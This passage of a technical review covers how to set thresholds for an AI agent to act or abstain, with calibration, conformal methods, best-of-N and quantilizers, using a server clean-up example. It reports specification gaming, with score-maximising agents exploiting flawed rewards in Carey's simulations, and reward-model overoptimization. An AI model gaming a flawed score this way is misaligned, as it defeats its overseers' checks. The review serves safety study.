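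The selector's probabilities were unreliable on 500 questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, 89% of the answers it released on TriviaQA were correct, but only 66% on NQ-Open. Its mean score on NQ-Open was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering, which scores zero. Automatic grading caused some of the shortfall by rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording. After a partial review by hand, the score was still negative at −0.004, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

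Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, also failed to teach a model to follow a stated threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each problem, and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

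They then had the model state its confidence p with each answer and applied the threshold afterwards. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of success. On a hard mathematics test, abstaining raised the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds, by 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 had not been trained this way.

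Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about who is lying, with a separate model for each penalty λ. Each model received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only when the probability of being correct exceeded λ/(1 + λ). The model trained with λ = 0 always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. Models trained with λ between 1 and 5 were wrong less than 2% of the time, and abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 20, which implies a threshold of about 0.95, the model stopped answering altogether.

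On competition mathematics, with a larger model, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but increased abstentions from almost none to 34%. Changing λ had only a weak effect on a single model given λ in its prompt, as in the other two studies.

These results favour keeping the estimate of p separate from the threshold, so that a change in costs needs no retraining. However, whenever errors carried a penalty, the fixed-penalty models of Mohamadi and colleagues scored higher than a model that stated its confidence. But a fixed-penalty model suits only one set of costs, and the server's costs change when the administrator goes home. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and the experimenters chose the penalty for a mistake.

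### When nobody knows the losses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An arbitrary threshold is fine in a test if the question states it, but meeting one doesn't justify running a command on a live server.

A designer who is unsure about L can use its average. Suppose G = 1 and F = 0, and L is equally likely to be 9 or 99. The average is 54, which gives a threshold of 54/55, or about 0.98. This is much closer to the threshold for a loss of 99 (0.99) than to the threshold for a loss of 9 (0.90). Underestimating L is usually the worse mistake. If the designer assumes L is 9 when it is 99, they will accept a command with p = 0.92, which has an expected value of −7. If they assume L is 99 when it is 9, rejecting a command with p = 0.95 gives up an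 expected gain of only 0.5.

Another approach is to limit how often the system may reject, which avoids having to estimate error costs, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes for classifiers. An administrator may find it easier to say that she can handle one request in ten than to quantify the harm of lost data. But this works badly when most pools contain nothing acceptable. If 72% of pools contain nothing acceptable, as in the earlier example, an agent that could fall back on only 10% of tasks would have to take an unacceptable action on at least 62% of tasks.

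As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1 and the agent never acts. This is sensible if the fallback is safe, but often the fallback could lead to the same loss. Let r be the probability that it does, so that F = −rL. The threshold becomes (1 − r)L / (L + G), which approaches 1 − r as L grows. When L is much larger than G, the agent should therefore choose whichever option makes the loss less likely. For example, if leaving the disk alone has a 2% chance of corrupting the group's only database, the agent should accept a command that is 98% likely to leave the database intact, however valuable it is.

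### When somebody else bears the loss

The threshold accounts for harm to other people only if L includes their losses. The administrator gains the disk space, but if the agent deletes the home directory, her colleague loses the data. If L included only her own embarrassment, it might be 1, and the threshold would be 0.50. Adding 98 for the colleague's loss raises L to 99 and the threshold to 0.99.

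Even then, adding up gains and losses can produce a result that many overseers would reject. If 50 people each gain 1 from the extra space, G is 50 and the threshold falls to 99/149, or about 0.66. The deletion, which scored 0.71, would now pass, although the colleague's loss is unchanged and nobody has asked for her consent. An overseer who objects to this needs a separate rule, such as one that forbids the agent to delete anyone's data without the owner's permission, whatever the value of p.

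### When the estimate of p is wrong

Chow derived his rule for a system that knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues later found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A designer could likewise set a higher threshold for deletions on the server if the evaluator tends to overrate them.

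The estimate only has to be accurate enough to show which side of the threshold the probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that at a threshold of 0.80, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Overestimating a command's chance of success enough to push it over the threshold does more harm as the stakes rise. The expected value of a command is p(G + L) − L, where p is the probability of success, G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. Overestimating p by d therefore overstates the value by d(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 9, a command that the evaluator rates at 0.92 appears to have an expected value of 0.2, but if its true p is 0.80, the value is −1. With L = 99, overestimating p by just 0.02 overstates the value by 2, twice the gain from a successful clean-up.

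## Calibrating the threshold on data

An evaluator's scores only roughly estimate the probability used in the cost formula, as Terven and colleagues found when they tested their selector on a second set of questions. A developer can therefore choose a cutoff by checking how often the candidates that score above it are acceptable.

### From a target error rate to a cutoff

Suppose the administrator has decided to tolerate an unacceptable command in at most 5% of the cases where the agent acts. To test a cutoff of 0.80, the developer runs the agent on past clean-up tasks without executing anything, and an expert investigates each command the agent would have run. Each task should supply at most one command, because commands from the same task tend to be right or wrong together.

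If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of finding no errors in n commands would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So if the expert checks 59 commands and finds them all acceptable, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. For a limit of ε, the expert needs to check ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) commands, or roughly 3/ε, and more if any of them are errors.

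| Limit on the error rate | Commands needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The table counts only commands that pass, so the developer may need many more tasks. In the earlier example, 72% of pools contained no acceptable command, so an evaluator that never errs would pass a command on only 28% of tasks. The developer would then need about 210 tasks for a 5% limit and about 10,700 for a 0.1% limit.

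These numbers apply to a single cutoff chosen in advance. A developer who tries 20 cutoffs and keeps one that passes has had 20 chances for a cutoff to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk of a wrong conclusion by 20, which raises the number of error-free commands required from 59 to 117. Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of the tests in advance, start with the strictest cutoff and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the developer can reach a wrong conclusion only if the first cutoff whose true error rate exceeds the limit passes by luck.

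Here is an invented example with a target of 5%:

| Cutoff | Commands that pass | Unacceptable | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 0 | 1.7% | Meets the target |
| 0.90 | 130 | 1 | 1.0% | Meets the target |
| 0.85 | 170 | 3 | 2.7% | Meets the target |
| 0.80 | 210 | 7 | 17% | Fails |

The developer keeps 0.85 as the cutoff. At 0.80, the observed error rate is 3.3%, which is below the target, but a cutoff with a true error rate of 5% would show an observed rate that low or lower 17% of the time.

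Commands near the cutoff can have a much higher error rate than the average for all accepted commands. Lowering the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 40 commands, of which four are unacceptable. With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 9, the 36 good commands gain 36 and the four bad ones lose 36, so running all 40 produces no net gain. The cost formula applies to each command separately, so the developer should also check the error rate just above the cutoff.

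### Conformal language modelling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, applied this kind of test to systems that draw several answers from a language model. They built on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that output a set of answers and guarantee how often the set contains a correct one. The standard method checks every possible answer. That is impossible for free text, so they build the set by sampling, with three cutoffs:

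1. The system draws a new answer.
2. It discards the answer if its similarity to one already in the set exceeds λ₁, or if its quality score is below λ₂. Otherwise the answer joins the set.
3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches λ₃, or when it has used up its sampling budget, which was 20 in the experiments. Otherwise it draws again.

The confidence score can be as simple as the number of answers drawn so far. It can also be the highest quality score in the set, or the sum of the scores.

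To calibrate the cutoffs, the developer needs prompts and a way to check whether an answer is good enough. For chest X-rays, the team checked whether an automatic labeller assigned the same 14 labels to the generated report as to a radiologist's. For each combination of cutoffs, they counted the prompts whose set contained no answer that was good enough. They then applied the binomial calculation behind the sample sizes above, correcting for testing many combinations. They chose a combination that met the target, gave small sets and wasted few samples.

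The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, that the sets will contain an acceptable answer for at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, at least 19 calibrations in 20 would produce a system that fails to include an acceptable answer for no more than 10% of new prompts. In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate over 100 trials never exceeded the target.

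This limits how often the system misses every acceptable answer, but a set can still contain one good command and nine bad ones. An administrator could choose from that list, but an agent acting alone could not. A second procedure in the paper is closer to an acceptance threshold. It splits the answers into sentences and keeps those whose confidence reaches a cutoff. The team calibrates this cutoff to limit how often the system keeps any incorrect sentence.

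When no combination of cutoffs meets the target, the method returns no setting, and the system must decline the task or give a trivial answer. The generator may be too weak, the number of samples too small or the calibration data too scarce. If each candidate has a 0.02 chance of being acceptable, as in the earlier example, 20 samples contain an acceptable one only 33% of the time, so no choice of cutoffs could achieve 90%. The developer learns this before deployment and can then improve the generator, draw more samples or decide not to deploy.

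The guarantee also depends on the labels. Quach and colleagues prove that it still holds if the labels are too strict, because any answer that meets a stricter standard is also acceptable to the overseer. It may not hold if the labels are too lenient. For example, if the expert approves the deletion of the home directory without opening it, a disastrous action is labelled acceptable in the calibration data.

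### Adding a way to abstain

Later conformal methods delete doubtful claims from a finished answer. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues object in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) that this can leave the answer incoherent or unhelpful, especially when its claims depend on each other. On the server, if a plan backs up the directory and then erases it, deleting the backup step because it is doubtful would make the plan more dangerous.

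Their method keeps or rejects whole answers. Another language model rates its confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier claims are correct, and the product of these ratings is the answer's score. Ten claims each rated 0.95 give a score of 0.60. The system draws a pool of answers, discards those that score below a threshold τ, and picks at random from the rest.

It also includes abstention as an option that always passes, with a small starting probability β. If a share q of the sampled answers pass, the system abstains with probability β / (β + (1 − β)q). With β = 0.05, it abstains 9.5% of the time when half the answers pass and 84% of the time when 1% pass. When none pass, it always abstains.

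To choose τ, the developer uses the calibration prompts to estimate the error rate at each threshold, counting an abstention as no error, and picks the lowest threshold that meets the target after a safety correction. An idealised version of the rule assumes that the developer knows the pass rates, and its correction for n prompts is 1 / (β(n + 1)). With β = 0.05 and a target of 10%, the developer needs at least 199 prompts even if no sampled answer contains an error.

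This guarantee is weaker than the one from Quach and colleagues because it limits the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, with no separate confidence level for the set the developer collected. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method gave more useful answers than deleting claims did, with the same statistical guarantee. However, a system that always abstains would meet any error target, so developers should also report the abstention rate.

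### Agents that take many steps

The guarantee from Quach and colleagues assumes that calibration and future prompts are independent draws from the same source. They note that this assumption excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on earlier ones. An agent's steps also depend on earlier steps.

One solution is to treat a whole task as a single case and label it unacceptable if any step was. Finding no unacceptable step in 59 complete runs would then support a 5% limit per task, with the expert judging each step. Limits per step can be misleading because an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 39% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps, if the errors are independent.

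*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes SPLIT, a planner that uses a labelled pilot to decide how many candidates to draw and how strictly to judge them. In one test, a coding agent with one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified. Rejecting patches that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt. Based on the pilot, SPLIT set no threshold in this case.

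A system can also use SPLIT to decide when to stop. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first program that passed the public tests solved about as many problems as a fixed plan and used 5–25% less of the budget.

However, Iyengar scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing, as the benchmarks described earlier do. An agent with access to the server needs both a pilot that counts a wrong deletion as worse than no deletion and a separate limit on the error rate.

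### Averages over tasks

Quach and colleagues point out that even a valid guarantee may not hold for a particular kind of task. Suppose 95% of clean-up tasks are routine, with a 1% error rate, and the other 5% involve shared research data, with a 60% error rate. The overall error rate is just under 4%, so the agent meets a 5% limit while getting most of the research-data tasks wrong.

The developer could calibrate each group separately, but would need at least 59 accepted commands from the rare group alone. Separate calibration also works only for groups the developer has thought of and the agent can recognise before it acts.

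Iyengar's experiments show that averaging can mislead even when the tasks come from the same benchmark. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of language-model judges varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on average judge accuracy predicted that using nine judgements instead of one would add 10.0 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates. The actual gain was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 predicted by a forecast that kept each pilot question's own error rates.

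The mix of tasks can also change after calibration. If research data grew to 15% of the clean-up tasks, the overall error rate would rise to almost 10% without any change to the agent. The agent could cause this shift itself by clearing away the easy files and leaving the difficult ones. Statisticians can reweight calibration data to correct for some kinds of shift, but Quach and colleagues did not test this.

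### Errors at the top of the score range

Calibration data can also differ from live use because of how candidates are selected. If the developer labels randomly chosen candidates but the agent uses the highest-scoring one in each pool, most of the labels are for candidates that the agent would never use.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this in terms of each score's rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score the generator could get on a prompt to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at rank u. The expected quality of the candidate that best-of-N selects is

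V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

The weight N uᴺ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1, so best-of-N depends on roughly the top 1/N of scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% almost half the time.

Suppose 5% of candidates are unacceptable in most of the score range, but half are unacceptable in the top 1%. About 5.5% of a random sample would be unacceptable, yet best-of-64 would select an unacceptable candidate about 26% of the time. Developers can avoid underestimating the error rate by running the whole selection procedure on the calibration tasks, with the same number of candidates per task as in live use, and labelling the selected candidates.

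Whether a very high score is good evidence depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. Suppose 10% of candidates are acceptable and have a true quality of 1, while the rest have a quality of 0. Each score is the quality plus a random error. The table gives the probability that a candidate is acceptable, given its score, under three kinds of error: normal errors, which follow a bell curve; Laplace errors, which are more often large; and Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, which are occasionally enormous.

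| Score | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 23% | 11% |

With normal errors, an unacceptable candidate would need a much less likely error than an acceptable one to reach the same high score, so raising the threshold helps. With Laplace errors, higher scores eventually stop being stronger evidence that a candidate is acceptable, and no threshold could meet a 90% standard. With Student-t errors, a score of 50 almost certainly reflects a huge error, and the candidate's quality hardly affects the odds of reaching it, so raising the threshold from 2 to 50 would make accepted candidates worse.

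Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern for best-of-N when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As N grows, the selected candidate's quality approaches the maximum with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors such as Student-t, it eventually returns to that of a random candidate.

Normal errors can also cause trouble if they are larger for bad candidates. In one such simulation, best-of-N eventually did worse than picking at random. A standard test of ranking accuracy may miss the problem, since the evaluator in one failing case still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

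Such failures were rare on real candidates. The team examined a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. Of 65 combinations of task and reward model, only six had below-average accuracy in the top eighth of scores, all in programming. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and by N = 32 it was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower than with a single random response.

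The risk may not be limited to programming. In a separate experiment, a reward model was given mathematics answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256. Removing the question in a different way did not reproduce the fall, so the input format may have caused it.

Gui and colleagues also tested a remedy in which they chose the largest safe N on half of the prompts and checked it on the other half. Across the six failing combinations, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Ordinary ranking accuracy and their measure of the top scores were about equally good at predicting where a cap on N would help. Neither can be used to show that an N larger than the developer has tested is safe, because a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

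### Accuracy that falls as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested much larger pools in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to generate answers to school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, accuracy rose and then fell, and at N = 8,192 it was 5.6% below the generator's own accuracy. With the three larger reward models, it was 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above.

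Their theory explains the rise and fall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by at most C/N + √(Nε²). Here C is larger when the generator rarely produces the alternative's answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's typical answers. Drawing more candidates reduces the first term because a good answer is more likely to appear. But so are rare answers that the reward model badly overrates, which is why the second term grows, doubling each time N quadruples.

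Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts each candidate with a probability that increases the further its score is above a cutoff. With the smallest reward model, this kept accuracy about the same as the generator's own instead of 5.6% below it. With the two largest reward models, plain best-of-N did about as well or slightly better.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier theory undervalues best-of-N. They measure how often its answer beats one from the original generator, a criterion closer to how developers train reward models. By that criterion, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen, but too large an N can still do harm.

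A cutoff calibrated with 16 candidates may be too low for 64, and any change in the number of candidates calls for new labels. An agent that picks at random among passing candidates depends less on the highest scores, but a larger pool still changes which tasks produce a passing candidate.

### Recalibrating after a change of generator

A new generator can make different mistakes, so an evaluator's old error rate may no longer apply. Iyengar used a more thorough test suite to identify incorrect programs and measured how often they passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, the better ones almost always had higher rates.

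A stronger generator also produces fewer wrong programs, so the error rate among accepted programs may go up or down. Suppose the tests pass every correct program, and the weaker generator is right 20% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Switching to the stronger generator then raises the error rate among accepted programs from about 5.7% to 7.2%.

Reward models showed a similar effect on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. A suite of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write better tests.

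Testing the evaluator on ten known wrong answers from the new generator can reveal a large change in how often it passes wrong answers. If it now passes 31% of such answers, it has only a 2.4% chance of rejecting all ten. But rejecting all ten does not restore the old guarantee. To claim a 1% error limit for the new generator, the developer again needs 299 accepted cases without an error.

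## Fixed thresholds compared with thresholds relative to the pool

An absolute cutoff needs hundreds of new labels whenever the generator changes. A pool-relative threshold, such as "accept the best quarter of the pool", needs none because it depends only on how the candidates compare with one another. However, a system that uses a pool-relative threshold cannot reject every candidate in a pool.

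### Three pools of commands

Suppose the agent on the shared server has three tasks and gets four candidate commands for each. Each command's score is the true probability that it is acceptable. One rule accepts every command that scores above 0.90, which is the right threshold when a good command is worth 1, a bad one −9 and the fallback 0. The other rule accepts the top-scoring quarter of each pool, here one command.

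| Pool | Scores | Fixed threshold of 0.90 accepts | "Best quarter" accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Mixed | 0.91, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Bad | 0.35, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | None | 0.35 |

If the agent runs the highest-scoring command that passes, the two rules differ only on the bad pool. There, the agent uses its fallback under the fixed rule, but under the relative rule it runs a command with an expected value of 0.35 − 0.65 × 9, or −5.5. That expected loss is about seven times the combined expected gain from the other two pools.

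Suppose an update to the evaluator lowers every score in the good pool by 0.15, to 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.45, although the commands haven't changed. The fixed rule now rejects all four and gives up an expected gain of 0.7, while the relative rule still picks the best one. If the scores were 0.15 too high instead, the fixed rule could accept a command whose true probability was only 0.76, with an expected value of −1.4.

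A relative rule uses only the candidates' ranks, so it treats the good pool and the bad pool alike. Tightening the cutoff from the best quarter to the best tenth doesn't change this. Ignoring absolute scores is useful with an ordinary reward model, whose scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but it also means the rule can't apply an absolute standard.

### Errors that a fixed threshold can withstand

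*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) describes a system that uses a fixed threshold to choose worked examples for a language model's prompt. A judge estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the system takes the first candidate whose estimate reaches the threshold τ. If none does, the system reports that there is no good candidate. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, an accepted candidate's true chance of success is at least τ − ε, and a report of no good candidate means that every candidate's true chance is below τ + ε.

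With τ = 0.90 and ε = 0.02, rejecting a pool shows that no command in it has more than a 92% chance of being acceptable. In the shifted good pool, ε is 0.15, so rejection shows only that every probability is below 1.05, which is true of any probability.

Random errors also loosen a fixed threshold. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) compares a fixed threshold with a fixed selection rate, where the threshold moves to keep the share of candidates that pass constant. In the paper's model, a candidate passes when its true value plus noise exceeds the threshold. The table applies this model to normally distributed true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using a threshold of 2 and independent noise.

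| | Share that passes | Average true value of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.3% | 2.37 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1, fixed threshold | 7.9% | 1.32 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1, fixed selection rate | 2.3% | 1.68 |

Noise more than triples the number of candidates that pass the fixed threshold, because ordinary candidates far outnumber good ones and so more are pushed above the threshold than below it. Keeping the selection rate at 2.3% raises the threshold to 2.83 and reduces the loss of quality. But under both rules, the average accepted candidate is worth less than the original standard of 2.

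A face recognition system compares a photograph with a gallery of known people, which may not include the person pictured. This closely resembles a pool with no acceptable candidate. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) points out that an operator must choose the score threshold before any photographs arrive. The study set one threshold, 0.495, under baseline conditions and kept it when the gallery and image quality changed. For comparison, it included an ideal threshold re-tuned for each combination of gallery and image quality. No operator could use this threshold, because tuning it requires knowing who is in the gallery.

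According to the study, agreement between rankings about which identity comes first is a more accurate sign that the person is in the gallery than a score threshold. This check requires more than one ranking, so it adds information that the ranks within a single pool don't provide. A designer could try a similar check with commands, but it would fail if the evaluator always ranked deleting the home directory first, because the rankings would agree on the wrong command.

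### Percentiles of the generator's own output

A designer can also compare a candidate with everything the generator might have produced for the same prompt. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) reject a fixed reward threshold because reward scales differ between prompts. Even with the same model, the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts. Their benchmark is the 99th percentile of the rewards the generator's answers to that prompt would receive. They chose it to compete with best-of-N, whose winner typically lands near that percentile when N = 100.

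For a response with reward v and a benchmark reward κ, they define the acceptance rate as

AR(v) = min{2eᵛ / (eᵛ + e^κ), 1}.

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge would prefer the response to one at the benchmark. At v = κ this probability is one half, so doubling it gives an acceptance rate of 1. The rate is 0.54 for a response one point below the benchmark and 0.24 for one two points below. A designer who asks for a rate of 0.9 will accept anything within about 0.2 points of the benchmark. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes v and κ equally, so the rate stays the same.

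Unlike "best quarter", a threshold at the 99th percentile of the generator's output for a task can reject a whole pool. The chance that at least one of N independent candidates reaches it is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 4% for a pool of four, 15% for 16 and 63% for 100. These figures are the same for an easy task and a hopeless one. A failed pool shows that the generator can do better on the task, and a passing candidate shows that it rarely does, but neither result shows whether the generator's best is good enough.

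Kalayci and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as an approximation to the probability that a user accepts the response, and they set it to 1 at or above the benchmark. This treats the top 1% of the generator's output as acceptable by definition. If the 99th percentile on some task is a command with a 0.35 chance of being acceptable, the command still gets an acceptance rate of 1. Their experiments could not reveal this problem because they measured quality with the same reward models that set the benchmark.

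The benchmark is also hard to measure. The system has rewards only for the candidates it has drawn, so it fits a curve to the rewards above the median and extrapolates to the 99th percentile. After 16 candidates, it fits the curve to eight rewards.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer also uses a percentile, but its purpose is to limit harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it formally. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under a trusted base distribution, and let U(a) be the action's score. For a chosen fraction q, the threshold is the lowest score that an action drawn from the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q. The quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, with each action's chance proportional to D(a). If actions tie at the threshold, it includes just enough of their probability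 to make up q.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q. No action can therefore have a probability above D(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost that the score misses, and c(a) is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the source.

MIRI gives the resulting limits on expected harm as 10 times the source's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Suppose again that a person issues a disastrous command once in 10,000 attempts, and that the disaster does 1,000 units of harm. The person's expected harm is 0.1 per command, so the limit is 1 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 10 for a 0.01-quantilizer. These limits hold no matter how badly the evaluator misjudges the command.

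The quantilizer's limit on expected harm is relative to the commands it samples from, so it doesn't set a minimum standard for what the system may do. If every command a person might plausibly issue on some task causes 5 units of harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is also 5, whatever the value of q. The guarantee for q = 0.1 allows up to 50, so the system satisfies it even though every command it could issue is harmful.

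A fixed threshold, by contrast, applies the same standard to every task, but it protects least against the evaluator's blind spots on tasks where almost nothing passes. An agent that draws from the source until a command passes picks each passing command a with probability D(a), its probability under the source, divided by the overall pass rate. The agent is in effect a quantilizer whose q equals the pass rate on that task. If 28% of commands pass, the expected hidden harm can be at most 3.6 times that of a single draw from the source. If one in 1,000 passes, it can be up to 1,000 times as high.

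### When quantilizing is worth it

A designer can turn the quantilizer's limit into an absolute test by putting the hidden cost on the same scale as the score. Suppose the source's average hidden loss is at most k, and hidden effects never make an action better than its score. Carey gives a more general form of Taylor's guarantee, which here becomes

expected true value ≥ (average score of the top fraction q) − k/q.

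If k is 0.05 and the top tenth of commands have an average score of 0.8, the guaranteed value is 0.8 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.3. The agent should act if the fallback is worth 0, but if the fallback is worth 0.5, acting is not guaranteed to be better. If the top hundredth average 0.95, the guaranteed value is 0.95 − 0.05/0.01 = −4.05, so choosing more selectively removes the guarantee that acting beats a fallback worth 0. Finding k is the hard part because it measures what the designer left out of the score.

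The guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the score. Carey shows that when hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either taking the highest-scoring action or copying the source has the best guarantee. When hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only copying the source has any guarantee. In his 2019 post *when to use quantilization*, he adds that copying can be best even in the favourable case. Making q smaller raises the average score but also raises k/q, so quantilizing helps only if some fairly common actions score much better than average.

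Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score measured how far right it was. The third was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He trained quantilizers on the highest-scoring human demonstrations. He then compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and agents that maximised the score.

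The maximising agents exploited the flaw in every task, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but larger values of q made little difference, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and it covers exact quantilizers, which the trained networks only approximated.

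The limit also compounds when an agent takes many steps. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a disaster that takes three particular steps can become 1,000 (10³) times as likely as under the source. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls them more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### How a fixed threshold weakens as the pool grows

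If a fixed threshold lets each unacceptable candidate pass 5% of the time and the evaluator's errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes in a pool of N unacceptable ones is 1 − 0.95ᴺ. That is 56% for 16 candidates and 81% for 32. With 32 candidates, the agent would therefore use its fallback on fewer than one in five of the tasks that call for it.

Drawing more candidates also makes an acceptable one more likely to appear. The next table shows the chance of a false acceptance, assuming optimistically that the evaluator always scores an acceptable candidate above the unacceptable ones.

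| Candidates | No candidate is ever acceptable | Each is acceptable with probability 0.02 | Each is acceptable with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% | 8% |
| 16 | 56% | 41% | 2% |
| 32 | 81% | 42% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 96% | 26% | Almost 0% |

On tasks where the generator is competent, adding candidates soon reduces the risk of false acceptance. On harder tasks, the risk rises for a long time before it falls, and on tasks where the generator cannot succeed, it only rises. The designer usually doesn't know in advance which kind of task the agent has.

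Iyengar limits how much false passes can lower the success rate of a system that picks at random among passing candidates and abstains if there are none. Its success rate is at most N times the average false-pass rate below that of the same system with an evaluator that misses the same good candidates but never passes a bad one, where N is the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, the limit is 1.6 percentage points at a false-pass rate of 0.1% and 80 points at a rate of 5%. At the 5% rate, the limit reaches 100 points with 20 candidates, so it gives no assurance for pools of that size or larger.

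These calculations change if the evaluator makes the same mistake on several candidates. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) studies how many tests an AI model should have to pass before release. It notes that the expected number of bad candidates that clear the tests is the number of bad candidates times the false-clearance rate, whether or not the errors are correlated. For 16 bad commands and a rate of 5%, the expected number is 0.8. If the errors are independent, at least one command passes in 56% of pools. If the commands are copies of one another, all 16 pass in 5% of pools and none pass in the rest. With near-duplicates, fewer pools therefore contain a false pass, but an agent that sees 16 passes may mistake them for strong evidence.

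The same paper shows why a fixed threshold can be adequate for one generator and too low for another. The share of passing candidates that are acceptable depends on the share of all candidates that are acceptable, and on the ratio of the false-clearance rate (the share of bad candidates that pass) to the share of acceptable candidates that pass. Suppose the evaluator passes 90% of acceptable commands, and the designer wants 90% of passing commands to be acceptable. If 20% of all commands are acceptable, the evaluator can pass at most 2.5% of the bad ones, but if only 2% are acceptable, the limit falls to 0.2%.

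### Counting every candidate ever tested

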